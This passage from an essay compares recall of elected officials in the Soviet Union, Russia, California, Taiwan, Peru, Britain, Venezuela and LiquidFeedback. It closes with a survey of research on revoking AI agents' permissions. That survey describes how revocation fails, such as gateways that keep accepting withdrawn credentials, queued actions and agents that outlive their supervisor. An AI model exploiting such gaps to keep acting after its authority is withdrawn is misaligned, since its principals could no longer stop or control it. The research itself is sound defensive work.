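Voters had very little choice of deputies. Kravchik quotes a secret instruction from the party's Central Committee on elections to the Supreme Soviet. He dates it to 1958, although the collection he cites covers documents from 1953 to 1957. Under the instruction, party committees had to allow only candidates with deserved authority among the workers and unconditional devotion to the party, and to prevent meetings from nominating anyone whom "hostile elements" might use.

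So Bezuglov's explanation becomes quite plausible if one replaces "electors" with "the party". The party picked people it trusted, and if it also controlled recall, it would seldom have had to remove them. The rarity of recalls therefore does not show that electors were satisfied with their deputies.

Polish expulsions allow a rough estimate of how many Soviet deputies might have warranted removal. Councils in Poland expelled 1.6 per cent of their members in three years, or a little over half a per cent a year. If Soviet deputies misbehaved at the same rate, more than 10,000 a year would have met the Polish grounds for removal. The 476 recalls of 1970 would then have removed about one in twenty of them, even if every recall was deserved.

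This comparison gives only a guess at the scale, because the Polish councils were judging their own members under a different law. But the official explanation could account for the whole difference only if Soviet deputies were more than twenty times better than Polish ones. Voroshilov's admission to the 1956 party congress is also evidence against that explanation.

Deterrence by the electors doesn't explain the low rate any better. In Bezuglov's time, a local deputy served a two-year term and had about a 1 in 2,100 chance of being recalled during it. Such a small risk would frighten few deputies unless they knew of cases like their own. According to the forum reply to tuomas, the authorities probably kept deputies' criminal convictions quiet to protect the soviets' reputation.

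Deputies had more reason to fear the party than to fear their electors. Many were party members, and the party could punish them under its own rules without consulting the electors. If the threat of punishment influenced how deputies behaved, it probably made them follow the party.

### The recall of judges

Voters were also supposed to be able to recall judges, and the records on judges show more clearly what happened when the law gave voters a right but officials kept the power. For the first two decades, voters did not have even the legal right. *Legal regulation of the termination of the judicial powers of the judges* (Sevryukov, 2013) traces the recall of judges to a decree of March 1918, which allowed the soviets that elected judges to recall them. By the end of that year the rule covered the people's courts, the lowest courts in the system. The rule mentioned no grounds or procedure.

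Judges had no fixed term either. In September 1920 the justice commissariat, the government department in charge of the courts, told local officials who had asked that judges served until the body that had elected them recalled them. A judge who displeased the local executive committee could therefore lose office at any time. Inspectors who visited Samara province in 1920 found places where the local authorities had broken up the courts and arrested judges without good reason.

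A new statute in October 1920 required detailed reasons for a recall and the approval of the provincial executive committee. The commissariat made some effort to enforce this. When Pavlov, a former judge from the Gomel area, complained that his district committee had recalled him improperly, the commissariat demanded to see the committee's reasons and the opinion of the provincial justice department.

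The duty to give reasons for a recall achieved little because almost any reason was accepted. After a court reform in 1922, provincial committees still removed judges with remarks such as "unsuited to the post". In May 1925 the justice commissariat approved dismissals for "loss of class vigilance". Provincial courts that suspected a judge of a crime sometimes asked for a recall instead of a trial, although they usually prosecuted bribery. Sevryukov thinks these unregulated recalls caused a disastrous turnover of judges and prepared the way for the purges of the 1930s. He has no national totals, and much of his evidence comes from the archives of one region, Kursk.

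Parliament then gave voters the right to recall people's judges. Under a law of August 1938, a judge could lose office only through recall or a criminal conviction. But Pastukhov (2026) reports in *Elections and Recall of Judges in People's Court* that nobody wrote a recall procedure, and that executive committees kept dismissing judges in breach of the law. For the first ten years, judges had no electorate that could recall them, because the first direct elections of judges took place only in the winter of 1948–49.

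In the 1940s, voters recalled few or no judges, but the committees regularly removed them. A count of recalls by voters would therefore have made judges seem more secure than they were. The recall figures for deputies may be misleading in the same way, since they leave out deputies who resigned under pressure or whom the party quietly dropped at the next election.

The republics finally adopted procedures for recalling judges in 1961 and 1962. These closely resembled those for deputies and gave the executive committees the same role. Even then, the committees could end a judge's term themselves "for valid reasons". The Supreme Court of the Russian republic raised this problem more than once.

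Pastukhov partly defends the committees' role. He argues that the state wanted to examine the grounds first to protect judges from baseless attempts to remove them, and that voters could still give their opinion. The worry is reasonable, because a judge who acquits an unpopular defendant may need protection from the voters. But the committee was a strange choice of protector, because it could dismiss the judge without a vote and might have an interest in the court's cases.

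He also suggests that people may have trusted the judges, since turnout at the first elections was about 99.87 per cent and only about 0.7 per cent voted against all the candidates. These numbers are as hard to interpret as a low rate of recall. They might reflect trust, but party committees had approved the candidates beforehand and officials worked to bring people to the polls, so the numbers might equally reflect how little voters could change.

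### Recall after the party lost its monopoly

Contested elections returned between 1989 and 1991, so those years ought to show how much the party's control had affected recall. If electors had already wanted to recall deputies and the party had stopped them, recall attempts should have become common once the party could no longer prevent them.

There are no counts for this period. The Russian republic kept recall in its October 1990 law on local deputies, and on 15 May 1991 it passed a law on recalling members of its own parliament. Neither law listed the grounds for recall, so electors could apparently act for any reason. The Soviet Union adopted a similar law for its own deputies on 3 June, but electors hardly had time to use it because the country ceased to exist less than seven months later.

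According to Pastukhov, Russia replaced the recall of judges by voters with removal by judicial or executive bodies in February 1990. Voters thus lost this power just as they were gaining real influence over other offices. However, the decree Pastukhov cites deals with the expenses of lay members of the courts, so the date may be wrong.

The nearest available figures come from a few years later. Russia's Central Electoral Commission counted attempts to recall local officials and deputies between 1996 and 1998:

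| Target of the recall | Attempts | Reached a vote | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads of municipalities | 66 | 24 | 13 |
| Deputies | 23 | 8 | 2 |

Groups of citizens had begun these attempts, and most failed. Nearly two thirds never reached a vote, and about half of the officials and deputies who faced one survived. One would expect this when the people who start a recall do not control its outcome. Bezuglov counts only successful recalls, so his figures cannot show whether Soviet deputies ever survived a vote. A list of failed attempts would be better evidence of the electors' freedom than any number of successful recalls.

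The comparison with the Soviet period is loose because Russia was in economic crisis, the law had changed, and recall was available only where a municipality's charter provided for it. Still, a country with very few recalls in the 1970s had many people willing to attempt one twenty years later.

Citizens also tried to remove nearly three times as many municipal heads as deputies, even though municipalities had many more deputies. This focus on the person who ran the town fits the picture of powerless Soviet deputies. In the Soviet system, that person usually owed the post to the party, and the voters' right of recall covered only the seat in the soviet.

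## Recall under contested elections and in voting software

Countries where parties compete for office can help show which faults are inherent in recall and which came from one-party rule. Voters there can usually start a recall, campaign for it and choose a successor the official's party dislikes.

### California and Taiwan

In California, voters can force a recall vote on the governor for any reason by collecting signatures equal to 12 per cent of the votes cast in the last election for that office. On the ballot, they choose whether to remove the governor and who should take over if the governor is removed. Edge Hill University's *What next for the Recall of MPs Act* (2024) mentions the state's two famous cases. In 2003 about 55 per cent voted to remove Gray Davis, a Democrat, and the Republican actor Arnold Schwarzenegger replaced him. In 2021 about 62 per cent voted to keep Gavin Newsom,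 another Democrat.

Putting both questions on one ballot means that the office is never empty, but a governor whom 49 per cent of voters want to keep can lose the post to someone who wins perhaps 20 per cent in a crowded field, because the successor needs only more votes than any other candidate. Two votes 18 years apart give little evidence of whether recall makes governors behave better, but they show that a recall can move an office from one party to another.

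Taiwan's voters faced a much larger attempt in 2025. President Lai Ching-te belonged to the Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), but the opposition Kuomintang (KMT) and a smaller ally controlled the legislature. According to Brookings' *Taiwan’s recall vote*, Lai's supporters asked whether opposition legislators were acting on behalf of the Chinese Communist Party, and the legislators replied that they were controlling public spending. A grassroots movement collected enough signatures to force votes on 31 KMT legislators. An analysis by the Council on Foreign Relations calls this perhaps the largest recall campaign in any democracy. The DPP needed only six more seats to flip the legislature.

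A recall in Taiwan succeeded only if "yes" votes outnumbered "no" votes and reached 25 per cent of the district's eligible voters (Global Taiwan Institute, *Results of the July 26 Recall Elections*, 2025). All 24 recalls held on 26 July failed. The "yes" vote passed the threshold in only seven districts, according to Kuo's *Taiwan’s Risky No-Holds-Barred Politics* (2025), and even there more people must have voted "no". The seven remaining legislators facing recall survived votes on 23 August, according to TRT World's *Taiwan’s opposition lawmakers defeat 2nd recall vote* (2025).

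The campaign objected to how a whole party behaved in the legislature. Recall in its pure form allows this, but it turned the votes into something like a second general election in which the DPP could gain seats but not lose any. No DPP legislator faced a recall vote, but the KMT does not seem to have held back on principle, since its own insiders complained that it had failed to get a single one onto the ballot.

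Like the recalls in Taiwan, the 1917 recalls of Constituent Assembly members were aimed at hostile parties. In Taiwan, however, the legislators' own voters decided, and they rejected recall 31 times. Electoral competition did not stop a party's supporters from using recall for party ends, but it kept them from controlling the result.

### Peru's local recalls

Peru has used recall more than any other country, and its recalls are the most studied. Its 1993 constitution introduced recall for local and regional officials. *Revocatoria de mandato en Perú* (Eberhardt, 2019) reports that 5,304 mayors and councillors faced a recall vote between 1997 and 2013, and that voters removed 1,739 of them. Of the 1,124 mayors who faced a vote, 303 lost their posts.

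A promoter first bought a kit of official forms. The promoter then had to give a reason, which did not need proof, and collect signatures from 25 per cent of the district's voters. From 2009, removal required a majority of the valid votes and a turnout of at least 50 per cent. Officials could not be recalled in the first or last year of their four-year terms. Promoters bought 5,800 kits up to 2013, and the authorities approved 1,159 requests, so most attempts ended before a vote, as they did in Russia in the 1990s.

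Artiles, Kleine-Rueschkamp and León-Ciliotta (2020), in *Accountability, Political Capture, and Selection into Politics*, cite an official finding that politicians who had lost the last election made up 22 per cent of the promoters in 2012. The real share was probably higher, since some of them used other people's names. Losing candidates also had plenty of voters to approach, because the average mayor elected in 2014 had won only 35.1 per cent of the vote. More than 90 per cent of recall votes took place in districts with fewer than 5,000 voters.

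Eberhardt describes the district of San Silvestre de Cochán, where every mayor since the law took effect had faced a recall. Flavio Barrantes promoted recalls against three mayors there between 1997 and 2009, then won the post in 2010 on about his seventh try. His defeated rivals joined forces with a former partner from his campaign, who said Barrantes had taught them to recall. They collected 752 signatures and had him removed in September 2012.

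Research by Holland and Incio, summarised by Artiles and colleagues, found that promoters filed more than half of the petitions as soon as the law allowed, when there had been little time to judge the mayor's work. According to an abstract on a University of Pittsburgh page, people start recalls more often after close elections and against women. But Holland and Incio found that a mayor's performance mattered once the recall reached the voters. Losing politicians decided which officials would face a vote, and voters kept about two thirds of them.

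This arrangement usefully gives rivals a reason to notice problems and initiate recalls when ordinary electors neglect to, since a defeated candidate may gain the mayor's office. But rivals have as much reason to attack a good mayor as a bad one, and perhaps more.

Artiles and colleagues measured one harm of this. They compared municipalities where the mayor had narrowly lost a recall vote with those where the mayor had narrowly survived one. Since the two groups should otherwise be alike, differences at the next election probably come from the removal. After a removal, the candidates for mayor had about half a year less education, were 22 per cent less likely to have been to university, and had less experience in elected office. Nearly all of the effect came from places where the recall's main promoter had run for office in the previous election.

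They attribute this to able people avoiding a post they could lose however well they do it. Voters offset much of the damage by choosing the best of a weaker field, and the new mayors were only slightly less educated, a difference that was not statistically significant. Even so, these municipalities spent less and collected less revenue.

The threat of recall also changes how sitting mayors behave, though not always for the better. *Testing Selectorate Theory*, a study of Peruvian municipal budgets by the research organisation NORC, found that mayors spent more on private goods, meaning benefits for particular people, when someone started a petition against them, and more on public goods when they faced a recall vote. This may be because a mayor can stop a petition by pleasing a few organisers but needs a majority to survive a vote.

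Welp (2017), in *Recall Referendums in Peru*, found that Peruvians were about as dissatisfied with their governments as people in neighbouring Andean countries. She attributes Peru's many recalls to a combination of weak parties and the rules for replacing recalled officials. If voters removed more than a third of a council, Peru held new elections for the empty seats. Recall promoters therefore tried to remove whole councils at once, and could then run for the seats themselves.

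A 2015 reform abolished these elections, and a substitute now replaces a recalled official. All recall votes in a term now happen on one day in its third year. In 2012, 1,304 officials faced a recall vote. The June 2025 recall covered some of the officials in four districts with a total of 5,611 voters, according to ONPE's *Cartilla de instrucciones para los efectivos de las Fuerzas Armadas* (2025), an election-office handbook for soldiers and police.

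The reform changed several rules at once, and Peru banned the re-election of mayors in the same year, so the new replacement rule may not fully explain the fall in recalls. But the fall is relevant to interpreting the low Soviet counts, because recall became rare in Peru while parties still competed and citizens still had the right to start a recall.

### The United Kingdom's Recall of MPs Act

British voters cannot start a recall themselves. Under the Recall of MPs Act 2015, a petition opens only if a member of parliament is sentenced to up to a year in prison, is convicted of making false expenses claims, or is suspended from the House of Commons for at least 10 sitting days on a committee's recommendation. A longer prison sentence removes the member automatically. If 10 per cent of the constituency's registered voters sign the petition within six weeks, the seat becomes vacant, and the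 recalled member may stand in the by-election that follows.

*Dealing with the bad apples*, a legal study of the Act, describes the five petitions held up to April 2024:

| Member and year | Reason | Share who signed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ian Paisley, 2018 | Undeclared holidays and lobbying for Sri Lanka's government | 9.4% | Kept the seat |
| Fiona Onasanya, 2019 | Prison sentence for perverting the course of justice | Nearly 28% | Did not stand; her party held the seat |
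| Christopher Davies, 2019 | False invoices | 19% | Stood again and lost |
| Margaret Ferrier, 2023 | Breaking Covid rules | 14.7% | Did not stand; her party lost the seat |
| Peter Bone, 2023 | Bullying and sexual misconduct | 13.2% | Did not stand; his party lost the seat |

The count understates the Act's effect because some members left before a petition could open. Boris Johnson, the former prime minister, resigned in 2023 after a committee found that he had deliberately misled parliament. *Dealing with the bad apples* lists up to eight members who might have faced a petition if events had gone differently. It concludes that the Act has improved accountability but recommends some reforms. Queen Mary University of London's *Recall* finds that the abuse many people feared has not occurred, except possibly in the much-debated Johnson case.

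Britain has avoided Peru's problem by giving defeated candidates no way to start a recall, but this also means constituents cannot remove a member for breaking a promise or voting against their wishes. Parliament did not adopt a proposal by Zac Goldsmith, then an MP, that would have let 5 per cent of constituents begin the process, 20 per cent force a referendum and a majority remove the member.

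The British law resembles the Soviet one in that an official body decides whether the question of recall reaches the electors. Members of that body have sometimes protected their colleagues. In 2021 a panel recommended suspending Rob Roberts for six weeks over sexual misconduct, but the panel did not legally count as a committee, so no recall petition could open. MPs closed the loophole that October but declined to apply the change to Roberts.

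Competition also makes it harder for those in power to shield a representative. When a committee recommended suspending Owen Paterson for paid lobbying, the government backed a plan to review the disciplinary process instead. Opposition parties refused to take part, the press objected, and the government gave way within days. Paterson resigned. A Soviet executive committee that failed to act on a recall request had no rival party or independent newspaper to embarrass it.

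### The names on Venezuela's petitions

Voting in all these countries is secret, but signing a recall petition usually is not, because officials have to check that the signatures are real. In Venezuela, people have suffered because their signatures were not secret.

The constitution of 1999 let voters recall any elected official, including the president, after half of the term. At least 20 per cent of registered voters had to ask for the vote. Opponents of President Hugo Chávez needed three petitions to get one:

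- **November 2002.** Almost 1.6 million people, out of about 12 million registered voters, asked for a non-binding vote on his rule. The Electoral Council accepted the petition. The Supreme Court overruled it, on the ground that the council had not been lawfully set up, and appointed a new council with a pro-government majority.
- **February 2003.** In a single day, 2.8 million people signed a request for a binding recall. The organisers submitted it in August, at the midpoint of the term. The new council rejected it because people had signed before the midpoint.
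- **November and December 2003.** Nearly 3.5 million people signed over four days at 2,700 stations that the council itself supervised. The council threw out 375,000 signatures and said that it could not verify 1.2 million more.

Without those 1.2 million, the third petition was roughly half a million signatures short. The people concerned had four days in May 2004 to return and confirm that they had signed. More than half did, which was just enough. Chávez won the August recall vote with over 59 per cent.

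By then the signers' names were public. Luis Tascón, a pro-government legislator, had put the first list on his website and later added the others. He said this let people check whether the opposition had forged their signatures, a legitimate concern. But in a televised speech before the third petition, Chávez warned that the name, identity number and fingerprint of anyone who signed against him would be "registered for history". A billboard in Caracas read, "Your Vote is Secret, Your Signature is Not."

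In the spring of 2004, the list of people who had signed the third petition went into Maisanta, a computer program that covered all 12.4 million registered voters. Typing in a voter's identity number brought up their address, whether they had signed, and whether they took part in certain social programmes. After the vote, copies of the program spread widely through government offices.

Hsieh, Miguel and colleagues (2011), in *The Price of Political Opposition*, studied what happened to the signers by matching the same database to the national household survey. The survey records jobs and pay but not names, so they matched people by date of birth, sex and place of residence, since few people in one small area share all three. This gave them 145,937 people surveyed between 1997 and 2006. They could not track individuals in the survey for long enough, so they compared the average signer with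 the average non-signer in each year. If signers suffered because of the list, the gap between the groups should have changed after the list spread and not before.

Pay and employment followed that pattern. Both gaps were roughly steady until 2004 and then moved against the signers. The detailed results come from the working-paper version by Hsieh and colleagues (2009):

| Outcome for signers in 2005–2006, compared with non-signers and earlier years | Change |
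|---|---|
| Earnings, all signers | Down about 5% |
| Earnings, people who signed the third petition | Down 8–9% |
| Earnings, people who signed only the earlier petitions | No reliable change |
| Having a job, all signers | Down 1.5 percentage points (1.3 in the 2011 article) |
| Working in the public sector | Down 1.7 percentage points |
| Working in the informal sector | Up 2.8 percentage points |

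The contrast between the petitions is the strongest evidence that the program caused the losses. People who had signed only the earlier petitions also opposed Chávez, and their names had been online too, but Maisanta did not list them. Because signers tended to be better educated, Hsieh and colleagues also checked whether economic changes had lowered pay for such people generally. Non-signers with similar education, or in similar occupations and industries, had no such fall in pay.

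Some doubt remains because those who signed the third petition did so after Chávez's warning and may have been more outspoken at work than other opponents. The data also cannot show who dismissed whom. In a separate survey of 1,248 people in 2008, about a tenth of those who had changed jobs since 2002 said politics had played a part, and others declined to answer.

The estimate leaves out anyone who was too frightened to sign. Nearly 1.4 million people signed one of the first two petitions but not the third. Some may have been unable to reach a signing station in the four days, but the threats probably kept others away.

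Even the measured loss is large compared with what one signature could achieve. A person who earned 1,000 bolívares a month and signed the third petition could expect to lose 80 or 90 of them, while adding one name to 3.5 million. The number who signed anyway suggests that people were either very angry or believed Chávez would lose.

Venezuela had competing parties and a secret ballot when this happened, so retaliation against people who ask for a recall is not limited to one-party states. The Soviet show of hands, however, exposed the voters as well as those who asked for the recall. Publishing the names in Venezuela did not stop the recall from reaching a vote, and nobody knows how much it affected the result.

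### Withdrawing a vote in LiquidFeedback

All of these recalls took months of organised work. Germany's Pirate Party, a small party that began with campaigns on copyright, tried a system in which members could take back authority without a petition or anyone else's agreement. In 2010 it adopted LiquidFeedback, software for what its supporters call liquid democracy. Members could vote on each proposal themselves or delegate their vote to another member on everything, in one policy area or on a single issue. The delegate could pass the vote on, forming a delegation chain, and any member could withdraw a delegation at any moment.

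Kling, Kunegis and colleagues (2015), in *Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy*, studied daily copies of the party's database from August 2010 to November 2013. The database had 13,836 registered users, who cast 499,009 votes on 6,517 proposals and made 14,964 delegations.

Power still became concentrated. Most voters received no delegations, while 38 people held more than 100 at some point. The inequality grew over the period, and members argued about whether these "super-voters" made the system undemocratic. After a party congress in 2011, many users stopped logging in.

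Members may have been content with their delegates, so concentration is not necessarily a failure. The super-voters also changed fewer results than critics feared. Kling and colleagues recalculated every vote without the delegations, and about 85 per cent of the results stayed the same. Super-voters who had enough votes to decide an outcome alone overturned the other voters' choice in only about one case in three.

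Kling and colleagues suggest that super-voters held back because members chose them carefully, because all votes were public and because they could lose their delegations immediately. The last reason is the deterrent effect that Marx and Lenin expected from recall, but the study does not test it against the other two. The study shows that members did withdraw delegations, but it gives no total and does not examine whether they did so because of how a delegate had voted. It therefore does not show how likely members were to withdraw a delegation when they had good reason to.

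Some evidence suggests that members did not watch their delegates closely. Before delegating, members had voted the same way as their future delegate 61 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for two members picked at random. Delegates differed more in how active they were. The typical delegate had voted on 64 issues, and the typical member who delegated had voted on 42. People probably delegated to avoid reading thousands of proposals, and they would have had to read many of them to check what a delegate did with their vote. The software let members decide on and carry out a withdrawal with almost no effort, but finding a reason to withdraw still took work.

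The public record of votes was supposed to help with that. But any member could become a delegate, so everyone's votes were public, under pseudonyms. Kling and colleagues suspect that this put pressure on super-voters to approve proposals, because a "no" from someone with so many votes could defeat a proposal and everyone would know who had cast it. A delegate under that pressure answers to the proposal's supporters as much as to the people who delegated their votes.

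Later work has looked for ways to limit the concentration of voting power directly. *The Fluid Mechanics of Liquid Democracy* (2018) accepts that the Pirate Party's super-voters seem to have behaved responsibly but argues that a more even spread of power would still be better. It proposes that members name several delegates they would accept. An algorithm would then choose among them to keep any one person from collecting too many votes, which would limit the damage a bad delegate could do before anyone noticed. The paper tests the idea with theory and simulations, so it does not show how real members would use it.

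### Competition, secrecy and effort

Britain removed the MP in four of its five recall petitions, Peru removed about a quarter of the mayors who faced a recall vote, and Taiwan removed none of the 31 legislators who faced one. Britain's higher rate may not mean that its voters were harsher, because an official body had already found misconduct in every British case, whereas in Taiwan and often in Peru the accusation came from political opponents. Britain also required far fewer signatures. If it had required them from 25 per cent of voters, as Peru did, only the petition against Onasanya would have succeeded.

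A high threshold can make recall useless even where parties compete. Colombia required signatures from 40 per cent of voters, according to Welp, and turnout was too low for any of its 33 recall votes to count. But when recall is easy, it may be used mainly by the people with most to gain from it, as in Peru, or many members may never think to use it, as in LiquidFeedback. None of these countries found a level of effort that stopped rivals from using recall but still let ordinary voters use it on their own.

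Electors need to see what their delegate does, but they also need secrecy to protect them when they try to remove that delegate. LiquidFeedback let electors see what their delegates did but didn't protect electors who tried to remove them. Venezuela protected people when they voted in the recall, but a list that the president's supporters could search exposed those who had asked for the vote.

The losers in Yaroslavl and Sormovo in 1918 refused to give up power, and none of these cases is comparable in that respect. Davis, the British members and the recalled Peruvian mayors lost their posts under a state that enforced the result. Chávez might have had to choose whether to leave if he had lost, but he won.

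## Technical studies of ending an AI agent's permissions

When a principal withdraws an AI agent's authority, the services the agent uses have to enforce the decision, as the state did for the recalls in California and Peru. The agent's authority can outlast the decision even if nobody resists it, because some services may not have received notice or may still be running tasks the agent gave them.

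### Expiry and withdrawal

A credential can expire at a time its issuer set in advance, as a deputy's term does. The issuer can also withdraw it early, which is closer to recall. Unlike expiry, withdrawal works only if a message reaches every service that accepts the credential.

Services need the message because they often rely on a token, a signed statement of what its holder may do and for how long. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, point out that a token's contents stay fixed once the issuer has sent it out. A service that checks only the token will keep accepting it after the principal changes their mind. They propose attaching conditions such as "expires in 10 seconds" to each delegation and checking them at every request, which requires the service to consult a live record.

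The delay matters more for software than for people because software works faster. Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, simulated an agent that performs 100 operations per time step and loses its authority while its credential still has 60 steps to run:

| How the credential ends | Limit on unauthorised operations | Result in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| It expires | Speed × remaining lifetime | 6,000 |
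| A check at the time of use, with some delay | Speed × (network delay + checking delay) | 2,400 |
| The issuer sends out a cancellation at once | Speed × network delay | 500 |
| The agent needs a new credential after 50 operations | 50 | 50 |

A person making one request a second would make 60 in a minute. Speeding up the procedure does little when recalls rarely succeed, but revoking a fast agent's permissions a few seconds sooner can matter a great deal, even if the revocation is certain to succeed eventually.

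The simulation mostly confirms the arithmetic in the middle column. The limit of 50 operations holds however fast the agent works, but it protects less well against a slow agent. An agent that makes one payment a week could use the same credential for almost a year, so the credential would also need an expiry date. The limit applies to each permission separately, so several agents in a delegation chain can exceed it together.

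### When a withdrawal has taken effect

Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, divide a withdrawal into six stages:

1. The issuer records it.
2. The issuer's system queues a signed notice.
3. The receiving system acknowledges the notice.
4. The receiving system stores it.
5. Every gateway, the software that passes an agent's requests on to a tool, starts refusing the credential.
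6. No forbidden action takes effect through any of those gateways during a set period afterwards.

They tested the gap between the fourth and fifth stages on 16 rented servers, with eight gateways and two receivers, each serving four gateways. They blocked the connection between one receiver and its gateways. That receiver still acknowledged and stored the notice, so anyone watching only the first four stages would have seen a success. Yet 112 of 225 test requests took effect. The result was the same in all 30 rounds, and in another 30 on a second set of servers. After the researchers restored the connection, no further requests got through.

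The researchers had assigned exactly 112 requests to the blocked half, so that figure doesn't show how often this happens in practice. The test does show that delivery records can look perfect while half the system doesn't apply the withdrawal. The records are identical whether or not the gateways enforce it, so the principal needs evidence from the gateways and from the files or accounts behind them.

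Liu and colleagues also ran an existing AI agent on ten tasks, twice each, and withdrew its authority after its first action. The gateways refused all 31 of the agent's later requests when they enforced the withdrawal. When the notice of withdrawal was only stored, they let through 344 requests, which made 145 changes to files and databases.

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), a white paper from the OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for digital identity, distinguishes ending an agent's session from removing its identity and entitlements. Even if every gateway refuses its credential, an agent that has lost only its session may still be on the lists of trusted accounts, where it remains a dormant threat.

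The reasons for withdrawing an agent's authority also differ from those for dismissing a person. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists leaked credentials, finished tasks, and changes to the agent's prompt or model. Unlike a deputy, who is the same person throughout a term, an agent can keep its name and credentials after its developer has replaced the model. A principal may therefore need to reconsider the agent's authority even though the agent has done nothing wrong.

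### Agents that authorise other agents

Suppose a company authorises a scheduling agent, A, and a billing agent, B. Both authorise C, which looks up customer records, and C authorises D, a mailing agent that another firm runs. The company then decides that A should no longer use C. C can keep its authority, because B still has the right to use C.

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, give a rule for such cases. They draw the agents as points and each delegation as an arrow, or edge, from one agent to the next. Call the whole graph G and the withdrawn edge e. A root is a principal whose authority the system takes as given, here the company. Write reach(G) for everything that can be reached from a root by following the arrows. The agents to stop are then

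reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})

where the backslash means "leaving out". In practice, the system lists every agent it can reach, removes the edge, makes the list again and stops any agent that has dropped off. These are the agents that had no path to a root except through that edge.

| Delegation withdrawn | Agents that still have a path to the company | Agents to stop |
|---|---|---|
| A to C | A, B, C, D | None |
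| Company to A | B, C, D | A |
| A to C and B to C | A, B | C, D |

A cruder system might respond to the first withdrawal by stopping C and everything below it, which would be too many agents, because B could no longer send out bills. A system can also stop too few. If B had never authorised C, withdrawing A's delegation should end the authority of both C and D, but a system that could detect only the company's own agents would stop C and not D, which belongs to the other firm.

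To compare these methods, Liu and colleagues recorded 500 runs of agent workflows and replayed 1,960 withdrawals on them. Stopping everything below the withdrawn edge was correct in 35.7 per cent of cases. This method wrongly stopped a shared agent in all 320 cases where a second agent still authorised it. Limiting the revocation to one organisation was correct in 49 per cent of cases, but missed at least one agent in all 880 cases where the revocation should have crossed an organisational boundary.

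The researchers designed the workflows, so these percentages depend on how often they made agents share. But sharing seems common in real software too. The researchers extracted 47 graphs from 28 applications by other developers, and 31 of the graphs contained a component with more than one parent.

Suppose C has authority from both A and B, and both withdraw it at once. Removing either edge alone stops no agent, so a system that checks each withdrawal separately against the original graph and then combines the results will also stop no agent, even though C no longer has authority from anyone. In random graphs, this shortcut missed at least one agent in about 21 per cent of nearly 40,000 combinations.

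The rule assumes that one valid path is enough for an agent to keep its authority. This works for a shared assistant but would work badly for a pyramid of councils, since a government authorised by thousands of soviets would keep its authority until the last of them withdrew. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that authority that requires several parents to agree needs a different rule. Their rule also only identifies which agents should stop, and relies on other systems to notify them.

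One way to avoid relying on delivery is to make authority lapse unless it is renewed. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a supervising agent that is shut down while the agents it launched keep running, unseen and ungoverned. According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, a "heartbeat" credential can prevent this. The supervising agent has to keep proving that it is running, and when the proofs stop, its descendants' authority expires within a fixed period. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) notes that the length of this period depends on assumptions about timing and keys.

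A heartbeat works well when a parent agent stops running. By itself, it does not help a principal remove one descendant while the parent keeps running, and a network fault could presumably stop agents that nobody meant to stop. *Always-On Agents* concludes that researchers have largely not addressed partial revocations or revocations that spread down a chain. VERA fills part of that gap.

### Queued tasks, payments and messages

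Even after every agent that should stop has stopped, work they started earlier may continue. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes an assistant that prepares a report, has another agent review it and sends it to a client. If the user withdraws approval while the message is queued, the message should not go out, but the mail system may send it anyway. If the mail system fails to confirm delivery, the assistant cannot tell whether the client has the report, and trying again might send it twice.

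In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested the stop controls in six widely used open-source toolkits for building agents. In all six, an action could still take effect after the toolkit had reported a cancellation. Whether this happened depended on details such as how a tool ran, which the person pressing the stop button would not normally see.

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes what a complete revocation would require. In its example, two principals have each authorised the same remote agent. When one of them decides to stop, its controller receives confirmation of the cancellation, revokes the original token and sees the local program exit. All three reports are accurate, but the program had already reserved something with a provider and left a message in a queue, and the remote agent can still use that message to turn the reservation into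 a purchase.

Shutting down the remote agent would wrongly end its work for the second principal. Zhu and Wang therefore define the end of one principal's grant of authority, not the end of all activity. They call a revocation finished when these conditions hold:

- Nobody can issue or extend authority under the old grant.
- Every service that could carry out a protected action has put up a barrier against requests that rely on the old grant.
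- The records account for every relevant action that a service accepted before its barrier went up.
- The records also account for every task in transit between services, since two services can each truthfully report an empty queue while a message is travelling between them.
- Shared work continues only after an explicit switch to another grant that is still valid and sufficient on its own.

The system can return three verdicts. "Quiescent" means the revocation is finished. "Not quiescent" means known work could still take effect. "Indeterminate" means evidence is missing or contradictory. The system never treats a lack of reply as success, however long it waits.

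Zhu and Wang tested a working version on 17 cases. The most informative ones used a task that was already scheduled when the controller intervened, so that only the intervention differed:

| What the controller did | Runs | What happened to the late action |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled the task | 2 | Accepted in both |
| Retired the grant, with no barrier at the service | 1 | Accepted |
| Retired the grant and put up the barrier | 2 | Rejected in both |
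| The same, followed by a restart | 1 | Rejected |
| The same, with a program that had loaded the old records beforehand | 1 | Rejected |

All 17 cases produced the expected results. A separately written checking program gave the same results and rejected all 44 records the researchers had altered to hide a mistake. The system returned six verdicts of quiescent, three of not quiescent and two of indeterminate. The remaining cases tested other things, such as the rejection of invalid records.

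The small number of runs matters little, because the cases isolate a mechanism rather than estimate a rate. The larger limitation is that everything ran locally. The "actions" were entries in a file, and no bank or mail provider took part. Zhu and Wang prove that the method is safe if every service keeps the necessary records and enforces its barrier, but they do not show that real services do this. If a service offers no way to inspect or block pending work, nobody outside it can tell whether its queue is empty or contains a payment. A principal whose agent uses ordinary commercial websites would probably often get the verdict "indeterminate".

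A finished revocation also does not undo what the agent has already done. A payment that the bank accepted before its barrier took effect stays paid, and getting the money back is a new task that needs its own authority. Recalling a deputy likewise does not repeal what the deputy voted for.

### Checking authority at the moment of action

The barrier works because the service checks the agent's authority when the action is about to take effect, and not only when the task starts. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) develops this idea for single actions. An agent might read an approval at nine o'clock and send a payment at ten, after someone has withdrawn the approval. Checking at one minute to ten would shorten this gap but not close it. The service therefore has to check the approval and make the payment in one indivisible step, and confirm that the approval covers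 this exact payment.

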